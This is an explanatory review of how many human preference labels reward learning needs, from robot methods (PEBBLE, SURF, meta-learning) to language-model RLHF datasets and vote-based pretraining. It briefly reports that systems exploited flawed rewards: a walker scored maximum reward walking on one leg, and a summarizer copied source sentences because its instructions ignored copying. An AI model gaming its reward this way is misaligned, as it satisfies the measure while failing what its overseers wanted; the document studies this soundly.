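PEBBLE starts with 10,000 steps in which the robot earns reward simply for reaching unfamiliar states. The software stores every state the robot visits. For each new state *s*, it finds the *k*-th closest state in the store, *s*ₖ, and gives the reward

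$$r = \ln \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

The robot earns 0.69 if that neighbour is 2 units away and loses 0.69 if it is half a unit away. Training on this reward teaches the robot to spread its visits over as many different states as it can. When the questions begin, the clips differ enough for a person's choice between them to be informative, so fewer early labels are wasted.

The software then requests comparisons in batches. With a budget of 1,400 labels for a two-legged walker, it requests 140 every 20,000 steps and finishes after ten batches. It prioritises pairs in which each option's predicted chance of winning is close to 50%.

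The policy trains with an off-policy algorithm, which stores past experience and learns from it many times. Such algorithms need far less practice than the ones Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which learn only from recent experience. The 2017 team avoided off-policy algorithms because the reward model keeps changing during training. Stored steps would keep the scores that earlier reward models gave them, and training on a mixture of old and new scores can be unstable.

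PEBBLE solves this by relabelling, which means rescoring everything in the store each time the reward model learns from new answers. After 100,000 steps, a batch of 140 answers therefore changes the rewards of all 100,000, including those from practice before the first question. Each label corrects much more of the robot's experience, with no extra work for people. Ibarz and colleagues achieved an equivalent effect on Atari in 2018 by storing no rewards and having the reward model compute them whenever the policy trained.

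### What PEBBLE saved

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with their own reimplementation of the 2017 method, called Preference PPO after its reinforcement learning algorithm. Both methods learned from synthetic labels. On three simulated robots that had to run or walk, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels did as well as its underlying reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels.

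These budgets are no smaller than the 700 to 1,400 labels that were enough in 2017, but the robots and simulated tasks were different. The evidence for a saving is therefore the comparison within the PEBBLE experiments, which depends on how well the researchers reimplemented the older method.

The harder tests came from Meta-world, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. PEBBLE matched training with the true reward on all six tasks tested, but used between 2,500 and 50,000 labels per task. At the 2017 contractors' speed of 3.6 seconds per label, 50,000 labels would take 50 hours.

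Lee and colleagues added the parts of PEBBLE one at a time on a four-legged walking robot. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and unsupervised pretraining improved it further. Adding the pretraining to Preference PPO also helped on two of the three walking and running tasks. The paper reports these results as learning curves and doesn't estimate how many labels the pretraining saves by itself.

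Unsupervised pretraining may save few labels on robot arm tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found that unsupervised exploration made no large difference there. A walking robot can quickly pass through much of its range of movement, but an arm that has to open a drawer must reach the handle and then pull it, which varied movement rarely achieves.

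### Getting more from each label

SURF (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) builds on PEBBLE and reduces the human labels needed in two ways. One is to use stored clips that nobody has judged. The reward model predicts which clip in an unjudged pair a person would prefer, and if it is at least 99% confident (99.9% on some tasks), SURF uses the prediction as a label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 99% confidence requires the clips' total predicted rewards to differ by about 4.6. Each round of training considers four unjudged pairs for every human-labeled pair and drops those that fall below the confidence threshold.

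The other trick is cropping. A person compares two 60-step clips, and the software then crops each to a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps and keeps the person's answer. This assumes that a person who prefers one clip would still prefer it with a fraction of a second missing. One label can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs, although they overlap heavily.

Both tricks work from the answers already given, so they add no information about what the person wants. They narrow down how the reward model can generalize from those answers. The model predicts the pseudo-label from the full clips and trains on the cropped ones, which pushes it to score nearly identical behaviour consistently. Pseudo-labels also helped without cropping, and Park and colleagues suggest that they work by pushing the model toward confident predictions. That would do harm if the model were confidently wrong, and performance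 did drop when the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 95%.

With the same number of labels, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six robot arm tasks tested. Its advantage was largest when labels were scarcest, at 50 or 100 labels for the walker.

Park and colleagues also claim a sixfold saving in labels on a task called Window Open, where SURF needed 400 and the 2021 paper had reported 2,500 for PEBBLE. But the 2021 clips were only 10 steps long, while SURF's were 60. SURF's 400 pairs therefore contain 48,000 steps of behaviour, and PEBBLE's 2,500 pairs contain 50,000. A person would watch almost the same amount of footage in both cases, so the saving in hours is probably much smaller than sixfold. PEBBLE still finished far behind SURF when it had 400 labels on longer clips, which is better evidence that SURF's tricks work.

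### Starting from other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained the reward model itself. A model that has already learned from comparisons about opening windows and drawers should need fewer to learn about doors. They used a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights ψ that solve

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

Here *Lᵢ* is the usual cross-entropy loss on comparisons from earlier task *i*, and α sets the size of a correction. The expression in brackets gives the weights after one correction on that task. The technique selects weights that predict well after a little training on any of the tasks, even if they predict badly before it. Suppose that in the earlier tasks, a robot arm had to reach points in every direction. No single reward suits them all, but with good starting weights, the model could learn the right direction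 for a new task from a few comparisons.

On a new task, the method resets the reward model to its starting weights after every batch of labels and retrains it on all the labels collected so far. Without the reset, it performed worse, but generally still better than PEBBLE.

The method solved almost all of six unfamiliar arm tasks with a twentieth of the largest number of labels used in the PEBBLE experiments. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels. In a separate test, the method was pretrained on ten running speeds and then needed about 100 labels to teach a robot to run at a new speed, 1.5 metres per second. PEBBLE was still far from the goal with 1,000 labels. The new speed was easy to generalize to because the pretraining had included 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second.

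| Method | Tasks | Labels per new task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Three walking and running tasks | 400, 700 or 1,400 | Preference PPO with 1,400 or 2,100 | Matched the true reward at 1,400; the baseline didn't |
| PEBBLE | Six arm tasks | 2,500 to 50,000 | Preference PPO with as many or more | Matched the true reward on all six |
| SURF | Three walking and running tasks | 100 or 1,000 | PEBBLE with as many | Clearly better |
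| SURF | Six arm tasks | 400 to 10,000 | PEBBLE with as many | Better on all six; matched the true reward on four |
| Few-shot | Six arm tasks | A twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets | PEBBLE with as many, and with 20 times as many | Matched the true reward on all but Button Press; on a par with PEBBLE at 20 times the labels |

The last row leaves out the labels used in pretraining. Hejna and Sadigh drew 6,000 comparisons from each of 25 variations of each of ten earlier tasks, for a total of 1.5 million. A program answered them all from the known rewards, so the pretraining wasn't strictly unsupervised. At 3.6 seconds per answer, people would have needed 1,500 hours. On a task where the number of labels needed falls from 50,000 to 2,500, the method saves 47,500, so it would take about 32 such tasks to save as many labels as pretraining used.

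Hejna and Sadigh point out that comparisons for old tasks can take less human effort to collect. If a policy already exists for each old task, the software can label comparisons by assuming that each policy does its own task better than the other policies do. The two researchers also expect pretraining to do harm when a new task is very different from the old ones. Something like this happened when the arm had to close a door. The pretrained reward model encouraged it to grasp the handle first, whereas PEBBLE made progress without pretraining, probably by slamming the arm into the door.

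### Why similar ideas had failed on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tried pretrained convolutional layers (the part of a network that detects patterns in images) and semi-supervised training, which uses unlabelled data, as SURF does. Neither significantly improved their Atari agents. The later methods differ from these attempts in several ways, and the experiments don't show which differences matter.

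Pretrained image layers affect how a reward model represents a clip. PEBBLE, by contrast, pretrains the policy, which changes the clips people see, much as the expert's recordings did on Atari. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained the reward model on comparisons from related tasks, so it learned what tends to make behaviour good as well as how to represent it.

In most experiments, the robots' reward models also had an easier task, because they received joint positions and similar measurements directly, whereas an Atari reward model has to find the ship or the ball among 28,224 pixel values. This can't be the whole explanation, because SURF also improved on PEBBLE when both learned from images, and with 200 labels it trained the walker about as well as the true reward did. The number of labels may matter too, since SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was greatest with 100 or fewer, whereas Ibarz and colleagues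 used between 1,100 and 6,800.

### Judges who make mistakes

A program that always prefers the clip with more reward is a better judge than any person. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark B-Pref to find out what happens to these methods when the judge is worse. It contains six simulated teachers:

- The oracle always picks the clip with the higher true reward.
- The stochastic teacher answers at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it often picks the worse of two similar clips.
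- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer if both clips are poor.
- The "equal" teacher calls a tie when the two rewards are close.
- The myopic teacher pays most attention to the end of a clip. Each step counts 10% less than the next, so in a 50-step clip the last ten steps get about two-thirds of the weight.

None of them gets tired or changes its mind about the task partway through. Each has only one flaw so that researchers can measure the flaws separately, but a real person may have several at once.

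Wrong answers hurt learning the most. PEBBLE and Preference PPO both learned fairly efficiently from the oracle, the skipping teacher and the "equal" teacher, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. At a 10% error rate, a label carries at most 0.53 bits, so some loss was unavoidable. Allowing for random answers, as the 2017 method did, helped only marginally.

On the four-legged robot, the hardest walking task, both methods did better with teachers that could skip a comparison or call it equal than with the oracle. The oracle picks a winner even when two clips differ only slightly, and the reward model then learns to give them different scores. Allowing skips and ties probably prevents that error, which suggests that human judges should have both options, as the contractors did in 2017.

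*RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from unreliable labels, took its oracle, "equal" and mistaken teachers from B-Pref. The benchmark has therefore made it easier to test methods on imperfect feedback, but researchers still choose the imperfections and write them into a program.

### Very few real people

The SURF and B-Pref experiments used no labels from people. Park and colleagues explain that human teachers would be ideal but would make it hard to evaluate methods quickly and with exact numbers. They also say that 100 or 1,000 labels take "only few human minutes". At the 2017 contractors' speed, 100 labels would take a few minutes, but 1,000 would take an hour.

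The human trainers in the PEBBLE experiments were the researchers. They taught the one-legged Hopper robot to do a backflip with 50 labels, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiments, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. The two backflips can't be compared by score, so they may not have been equally good.

Hejna and Sadigh collected feedback from four users, all of whom already knew about robot learning. One of them trained policies on four tasks, taking between 22 minutes and an hour per task while four policies learned in parallel. Pairs of clips on which the reward models disagreed often looked identical to a person, so the researchers let users skip questions and mixed in more random pairs. On the arm tasks, pretraining made the clips easier to tell apart because the arm was already interacting with objects.

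All four users also taught a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target, with 48 labels per policy. Each got a better result with the pretrained reward model than with PEBBLE. Performance began to fall, however, when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

The same study moved policies from simulation to a real arm. With the pretrained reward model, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres with PEBBLE. Both distances were larger than the 2.5 centimetres the researchers set as their standard for success.

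Small samples like this are still normal, and Kharyal and colleagues had only eight people try their rating method in 2026. The label counts in the table above are the number of error-free answers a program had to give. A person may need to give a different number, because Metcalf and colleagues found that human and synthetic labels diverge late in training.

### One reward model for many robots

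Hejna and Sadigh trained their reward model on ten tasks with one simulated arm. By 2026, researchers were training reward models on recordings of real robots doing many jobs. Most of these models start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. The aim is a reward model that can score a new task without any labels for it.

*TOPReward* (2026) describes two reward models for robots. Robo-Dopamine learned from more than 3,400 hours of robots handling objects, but it needs extra demonstrations for each new task. RoboReward learned from a large set of recordings that people had marked for success and progress, but its scores are noticeably worse on some robots and camera angles. *RoboReward* (2026) also tested 22 existing vision-language models as reward functions on successful and failed attempts. Some earlier tests used only successes, so they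 couldn't show whether a model would reward a failure.

Collections of demonstrations contain few failures, so several methods create them. According to the overview in *Dream2Reward* (2026), a method called ReWiND learns to estimate progress from a few demonstrations and creates failures by playing recordings backwards, so that a finished task appears to be undone. D-REX used random moves for a similar purpose in 2019. *Robometer* (2026) is trained on progress through each recording and on comparisons between whole recordings, and is meant to work on tasks and robots it hasn't seen.

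The research disagrees about whether a new task needs any training data. *TOPReward* claims that existing vision-language models can already track progress without further training, if the software reads the probabilities the model gives to possible next words instead of asking it to write down a score. *Robometer* warns that using such models directly often gives noisy or inconsistent rewards. (Whether a vision-language model can take over the comparisons themselves is a separate question.)

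People may also want more from a robot than progress toward finishing a task. Lee and colleagues found that a walker trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, and they needed 200 comparisons to make it use both. Hejna and Sadigh give the example of driving, where safety and comfort matter as well as arriving. A general reward model might detect that a robot has reached its goal but still need new labels to learn how the user wants it to get there.

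## How many human comparisons have language models been trained on?

Language models learn from a vast amount of ordinary text before anyone judges what they write, so the ones researchers began training on human preferences in 2019 had far more unsupervised pretraining than the robots. Published label counts still grew from 5,000 in 2019 to more than 1.4 million in 2023, though part of that growth comes from researchers counting different things.

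Papers collect and count human feedback in different ways. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) counted each choice of the best of four texts as one label. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) counted choices between two summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, counted prompts, and a person ranked between four and nine responses to each one. Anthropic collected pairs of responses for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), and Meta did the same for *Llama 2* (2023). For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), people rated each response separately from 0 to 4 on five qualities,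 such as correctness.

The last column below gives each count in pairs. Choosing the best of four texts gives three pairs, because the winner beats each of the others. Ranking four responses compares six pairs, and ranking nine compares 36.

| Year | Source | What people judged | Published count | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | The style of a short passage | 5,000 choices from four, per style | 15,000 |
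| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries | 60,000 choices from four, per collection of texts | 180,000 |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 pairs | 64,832 |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Helpful and harmless replies in a chat | About 160,000 pairs | About 160,000 |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to customers' requests | About 33,000 ranked prompts | 200,000 to 1.2 million |
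| 2023 | *Llama 2* | Helpful and safe replies in a chat | 1,418,091 pairs | 1,418,091 |
| 2024 | *HelpSteer2* | Responses on about 1,000 topics | 10,679 prompts with two rated responses each | Up to 10,679 |

As with the ranked performances in T-REX, many of the pairwise comparisons in a ranking follow from the others, and a ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits of information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. It predicted preferences much better when they processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

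The Anthropic figure is the size of the company's released datasets, as given in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and collect training data. Meta counted 166,353 comparisons in the same data and 176,625 in OpenAI's summarization data, nearly three times the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues reported for the latter. OpenAI released evaluation data along with the training labels, which may explain some of the gap.

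### 5,000 labels for a style, 60,000 for a summary

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI started from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 774 million parameters. Their reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new last layer that produced a score. For the style tasks, the policy read a passage from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Labellers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations or, in a separate run, the most vividly descriptive.

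People preferred continuations from a policy trained on 5,000 labels to those from the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels instead made no clear difference, and neither did collecting labels while the policy trained. For happiness, 2,500 labels were enough. On the same task, people preferred the policy trained on human labels to one trained on scores from a classifier of Amazon reviews in 77% of cases.

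Summarization took 60,000 labels, twelve times as many, and the results were worse. The researchers used news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. The trained policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, which made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to those written by people 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

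The instructions help explain the copying. They required labellers to mark down summaries that included information missing from the text but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are nearly always accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 11 of 30 from a policy that had first trained on human-written summaries and copied far less. Labellers could also work faster by checking whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source.

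When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. They agreed with the labellers only 38% to 46% of the time. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed somewhat from the researchers' own. In the researchers' tests, doubling the labels from 30,000 to 60,000 didn't reliably help. The policy with 60,000 labels won 62% of comparisons on news but only 40% on Reddit.

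Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the labels, and thought collecting them online had lowered it. The labelling company had to return answers quickly while training ran, so by the time it identified a careless worker, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. The researchers planned to collect labels in large batches instead, with time to check each batch before training on it.

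### Closer contact with labellers

Stiennon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, did this a year later with summaries of Reddit posts. They compared summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing the instructions. During paid training, new labellers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid them by the hour, answered questions in a shared chat room, and discussed disagreements with some of them on video calls. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, labellers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once a reader knows the full story.

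Labellers agreed with the researchers on which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The largest policy had 6.7 billion parameters, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after a correction for length. It also summarized news articles well without any training on them.

The new experiment had better labels, but its policy was also almost nine times the size of the 2019 one and had first been trained on human-written summaries. In 2019, that extra step alone cut the share of copied sentences in summaries of Reddit posts from 71% to 6%. The two experiments used similar numbers of labels and got very different results, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference came from the labellers.

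Stiennon and colleagues estimate that this careful labelling took thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, about thirty times as long as contractors spent on Atari clips in 2017. The project used about twelve times as many labels as one Atari game, but several hundred times as many hours. At the prices Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, 2,000 hours of labelling would cost $14,500, and the 320 days of GPU time needed to train the largest policy would cost about $8,000.

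The team also trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and tested how often each model predicted the human choice on new pairs. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 labels to 64,000 added a little over three points. Matching the gain from a model twice as large would take about three times as many labels.

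Removing the labels that labellers had marked as low-confidence made the reward model worse, and leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the others didn't improve it.

Taking the majority of three people's labels for the same pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But if the researchers' choice counts as the right answer, the majority label carries at most 0.22 bits of information, while three single labels on three different pairs carry at most 0.43 bits in total. This calculation supports Stiennon and colleagues' usual practice of collecting one label per pair.

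### Fourteen weekly batches at Meta

Meta extended the practice of collecting comparisons in batches to a general chat model. An annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model, chose the better response, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. As labels accumulated, Meta trained a new reward model and a new policy, then collected comparisons on the new policy's responses.

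The first weekly batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth 249,356. The first seven batches made up a fifth of the total, and the last three made up 45%. Meta was hiring more annotators throughout, and the existing ones worked faster as they learned the task.

Later pairs were harder to label. Annotators began with simple prompts and moved on to complex ones, and the average response grew from 159 tokens to 259. As the model improved, both responses were more often good, and annotators marked a sharply higher share of pairs as negligibly different. A reward model learns little from such pairs. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the human choice 81% of the time when one response was significantly better and 55% of the time when the difference was negligible, which is barely better than chance. Its accuracy across all helpfulness pairs was 63%.

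Meta doesn't report how many hours the comparisons took, but we can make a rough lower estimate from the length of the responses. Two average responses total about 350 words, which take about a minute and a half to read. Reading every pair once would have taken about 35,000 hours, not counting the time spent writing prompts, reading the earlier conversation or choosing a response.

A comparison shows only which of two responses is better, so Meta also asked annotators to record whether each response in its safety data was safe. In 35% of the pairs, both responses were unsafe.

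Meta found that accuracy was still rising with more labels at 1.4 million comparisons. If each doubling of the labels still added 1.1 points, as it did for Reddit summaries, then 22 times as many labels as Stiennon and colleagues used would add about five points. It is not known whether the same rate applies to chat.

### What developers stopped publishing

Meta kept collecting human labels after Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six more rounds of annotation. For some of the data, annotators also edited the response they had chosen, which produced a ranking of three responses. Anthropic became less open, disclosing when it released Claude 2 in 2023 that it had added some human feedback in languages other than English. *Decoding Alignment* found no figure for the amount, for that model or for later work.

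Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. He says the balance between human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is unknown. Outsiders can't tell whether the number of human labels used for these models has risen or fallen since 2023.

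Published counts would also leave out labels that developers bought and didn't use. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over roughly six weeks. Buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems, and he thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never reaches a final model. On a smaller scale, Ziegler and colleagues left the test questions they used to find reliable workers out of their reported totals. For a short training run, those questions could easily outnumber the labels needed.

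### More labels in total, fewer for each task

In 2017, an agent learned one Atari game from 5,500 labels. The total for language models later passed a million, but Llama 2's reward model had to score replies to almost anything a person might type, not just play in one game. The larger total therefore doesn't show that pretraining was of little use. The number of labels per task fell from 2020 onward.

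| Training data | What counts as one task | Labels per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Writing in one style | 5,000 choices from four |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarizing Reddit posts | 64,832 pairs |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Summarizing any text | About 1,400 rankings |
| *Llama 2* | One of 1,000 topics | About 1,400 pairs |
| *HelpSteer2* | One of about 1,000 topics | About 11 prompts |

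These figures are rough. Ouyang and colleagues report that 4.2% of customers' prompts asked for a summary, and the estimate applies that share to all 33,000 prompts, including those labellers wrote. The resulting 1,400 rankings contain between 8,000 and 50,000 pairs, so the fall since 2020 might be as small as a quarter. The figure of 1,000 topics in *HelpSteer2* comes from *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), and the Llama 2 row uses the same number and assumes that the labels were spread evenly. A topic is also not the same as a task, and dividing requests more finely would give fewer labels per category.

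Llama 2 had fewer labels per task than the Reddit project, whichever of these choices we make. The two would be equal only if Llama 2's data covered 22 tasks, and the real number must be far higher, because its annotators wrote their own prompts, on subjects from factual questions to creative writing.

One label can help with more than one task, which counting labels per task ignores. If a person asks for an answer in a single sentence and a labeller rejects the longer of two responses, the reward model learns something about obeying limits that also applies to summaries, emails and recipes. Ouyang and colleagues saw signs of this. InstructGPT could summarize code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its training data. More than 96% of that data was in English, so all other languages together had fewer than about 1,300 ranked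 prompts.

Even if each task needs few labels, a developer who wants a model that answers every kind of request has to collect labels for a wide range of them. Labels also go out of date. Lambert says comparisons work best when the responses come from the same family of models as the one in training, because each model has its own patterns of writing. For Llama 3, Meta collected new labels in every round, though it still found the old ones useful and trained the reward model on all the preference data available in each round.

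### Can fewer, better labels replace many?

*HelpSteer2* has 10,679 prompts, about a fifteenth the size of Anthropic's release, but its title describes it as a dataset "for training top-performing reward models". Each prompt has two responses with five ratings each, or about 107,000 ratings in total. The instructions define each score. For correctness, a 4 means the response is completely accurate and a 2 means it mixes correct and incorrect information. Labellers could also mark that they couldn't verify an important claim, much as the contractors in 2017 could answer "can't tell". The newer *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers a wide range of tasks and languages, and Lambert counts the HelpSteer series as the largest recent human preference data released for models.

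If a dataset competes with one fifteen times its size, fewer labelling mistakes can't be the only reason. By the earlier calculation, a label from people who agree 90% of the time carries less than five times as much information as one from people who agree 60% of the time. Ratings on five qualities can carry more information than a single choice. Starting models have also improved since 2022, and Stiennon and colleagues found that using a larger model can help more than doubling the number of labels. A fair test would hold the starting model and the labelling hours fixed and vary only how the labels were collected.

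Meta got closer to such a test with demonstrations, the example answers on which a chat model trains before any comparisons. Preferring quality to quantity, its researchers set aside millions of examples from other sources, used a smaller number written by their own annotators, and saw notable improvements. They stopped at 27,540 because, in 180 examples they examined, the model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written. They moved annotators to comparisons instead, and collected more than fifty times as many comparisons as demonstrations.

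These choices are compatible because comparisons stay useful for longer than written answers. A person's written answer stops being useful once the model writes as well as that person does, but people can still choose between two answers that they couldn't have written themselves. Comparisons also tolerate random error fairly well, as with the low-confidence summary labels, because mistakes in both directions partly cancel out. They don't correct for instructions that leave something out, like the 2019 instructions that didn't mention copying. Training and talking to the labellers before and during collection, as OpenAI did in 2020, can reveal such a gap in time to fix it, but removing doubtful labels afterwards can't.

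## Why can a pretrained language model learn a preference from few labels?

Llama 2's reward model had about 1,400 comparisons per topic, a quarter of the number used for one Atari game in 2017, even though advice on a tenancy dispute is harder to judge than a clip of BeamRider. Pretraining on ordinary text could reduce the number of labels needed in several ways.

Pretraining may give a network features that make preferences simple to represent. To predict the next word well, the network has to represent whether a passage is polite, whether it answers the question and whether it contradicts itself. The comparisons then only need to determine a weight for each feature, which in the theory of linear rewards means a smaller *d* and fewer labels. If this is right, a larger and better pretrained model should need fewer labels, and a network that starts from random weights should need far more.

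The pretraining text may also contain judgments of quality. People post reviews, correct bad advice and argue in public about which answer is right. A network pretrained on this text might be able to tell good answers from bad ones before it is trained on any labels. If so, these public judgments should be able to replace some of the labels that developers pay for.

Labels may also transfer between subjects, as InstructGPT's ability to summarize code suggested. If so, a reward model trained on one subject should do well on others. Transfer depends on features that the subjects share, so evidence of transfer is also partly evidence that features matter.

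### Too few bits to learn English from

These reward models can't have learned language from the comparisons. The labels on Anthropic's 160,000 or so pairs carry at most 160,000 bits, enough to store about 3,500 words. The models that Anthropic trained on them had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so the labels provide less than 2.5 bits for each token in the vocabulary. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes how Anthropic pretrained models of this design on 400 billion tokens of web pages, books and code.

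A network trained from random weights could do better than chance on comparisons without understanding the responses, for instance by scoring longer ones higher. Anthropic's researchers varied the size of their models but pretrained all of them on language, so their results don't show how many labels a network without pretraining would need.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the last. Accuracy at predicting people's choices rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of labels doubled, so going from 10,000 labels to 20,000 helped about as much as going from 70,000 to 140,000. Each step up in model size also added a roughly constant amount, so a bigger model could reach the same accuracy with fewer labels, as the explanation from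 features predicts. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same trade-off for summaries, but the trends were less regular when the Anthropic team trained its models on those summary labels.

Size is an imperfect test of the features, because a bigger network can also fit more complicated rewards.

### Judging before any labels

Askell and colleagues tested how well a language model could judge responses without preference labels. They put 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words, before each question. This significantly improved the model's accuracy at choosing the better of two responses on a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the gain from such simple measures grew with model size. None of the invented conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often refused such requests. They must have learned from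 ordinary text how a considerate assistant would behave.

*Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024) describes AlignEZ, a method that uses no human labels. It prompts a pretrained model to describe helpful and harmful traits and write its own noisy preference pairs, then uses those pairs to find directions in the model's internal representations that correspond to better behaviour. Steering the model along these directions improved its results by up to 19.9% across four tasks and four model designs. AlignEZ adjusts a policy instead of training a reward model, but the directions it finds must already exist in the pretrained model.

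Preference labels still improved accuracy a lot. On Askell and colleagues' test, Anthropic's 2022 reward models chose the better response 86% of the time, far more often than any of the models trained without preference labels. People average 75% on the same test, according to Google's paper on its PaLM language model.

### Learning from votes on the internet

Askell and colleagues then added a stage, called preference model pretraining, between language pretraining and training on paid labels. In this stage, the reward model learns from public judgments that cost the developer nothing. They used 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 1.1 million pairs of comment threads from Reddit, and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia pairs, they found edits that undid suspected vandalism and counted the restored version as the better one.

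Each Stack Exchange answer scores log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with 15 scores 4. If the asker accepted the answer with 7 upvotes, both score 4, so the software doesn't use the pair.

After pretraining the models on votes, the researchers trained them on seven other datasets. One contained comparisons of summaries, one tested whether a model could pick the most sensible continuation of a described event, and five contained ethical questions. With 500 labelled pairs, pretraining on votes significantly improved models with more than about a billion parameters and did nothing for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less. The large models had learned something general from the votes, since votes on programming answers have little to do with ethical questions.

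This extra stage could also do harm. Askell and colleagues got better results when they discarded the forum's rankings and trained the model only to tell good answers from bad ones, an advantage of 5 percentage points at 500 labels and 2 at 5,000. They suspected that a model that has learned one ranking must unlearn it before learning another. To test this, they invented a ranking of 676 meaningless symbols and pretrained models on shuffled versions of it. The more they shuffled the ranking, the more labels a model needed to learn the real one. With enough shuffling, it needed more labels than a model that skipped the extra stage.

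Askell and colleagues also separated the effect of the votes from the effect of reading more good answers. Models that only learned to imitate the better answer in each pair did no better than models without the extra stage. Models trained only on which answer had won did better when there were few labels but fell behind as labels accumulated. Only models that did both kept an advantage. They suspect that a model trained on votes alone learns trivial cues, such as text length or how often certain words appear, and that imitation forces it to attend to the language.

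### Fifteen million votes

Four years later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the votes themselves in *WorldPM*. They first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model picked the right response, where guessing would score 50. ArmoRM is an openly available reward model included for reference.

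| Training data | Choices by chatbot users | Correct answers against incorrect ones | A mixed test of chat, reasoning and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 |

The mathematics row is the best evidence for transfer. A model trained only on votes about mathematics predicted what chatbot users prefer as well as a model trained on the whole site, and better than ArmoRM. The other rows show how much the source matters for the same number of judgments. On the mixed test, a model trained on 800,000 votes from Stack Exchange scored 15 points higher than one trained on 800,000 from Quora.

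Wang and colleagues then trained models of three sizes on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. On tests that hide a factual error or an irrelevant reply among good answers, all three sizes kept improving as they saw more votes. On coding, mathematics and science questions with a right answer, only the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two of the tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, learned nothing from the votes that carried over to any of these tests. This difference between models trained on the same data fits the idea that labels mostly draw on knowledge already in the network.

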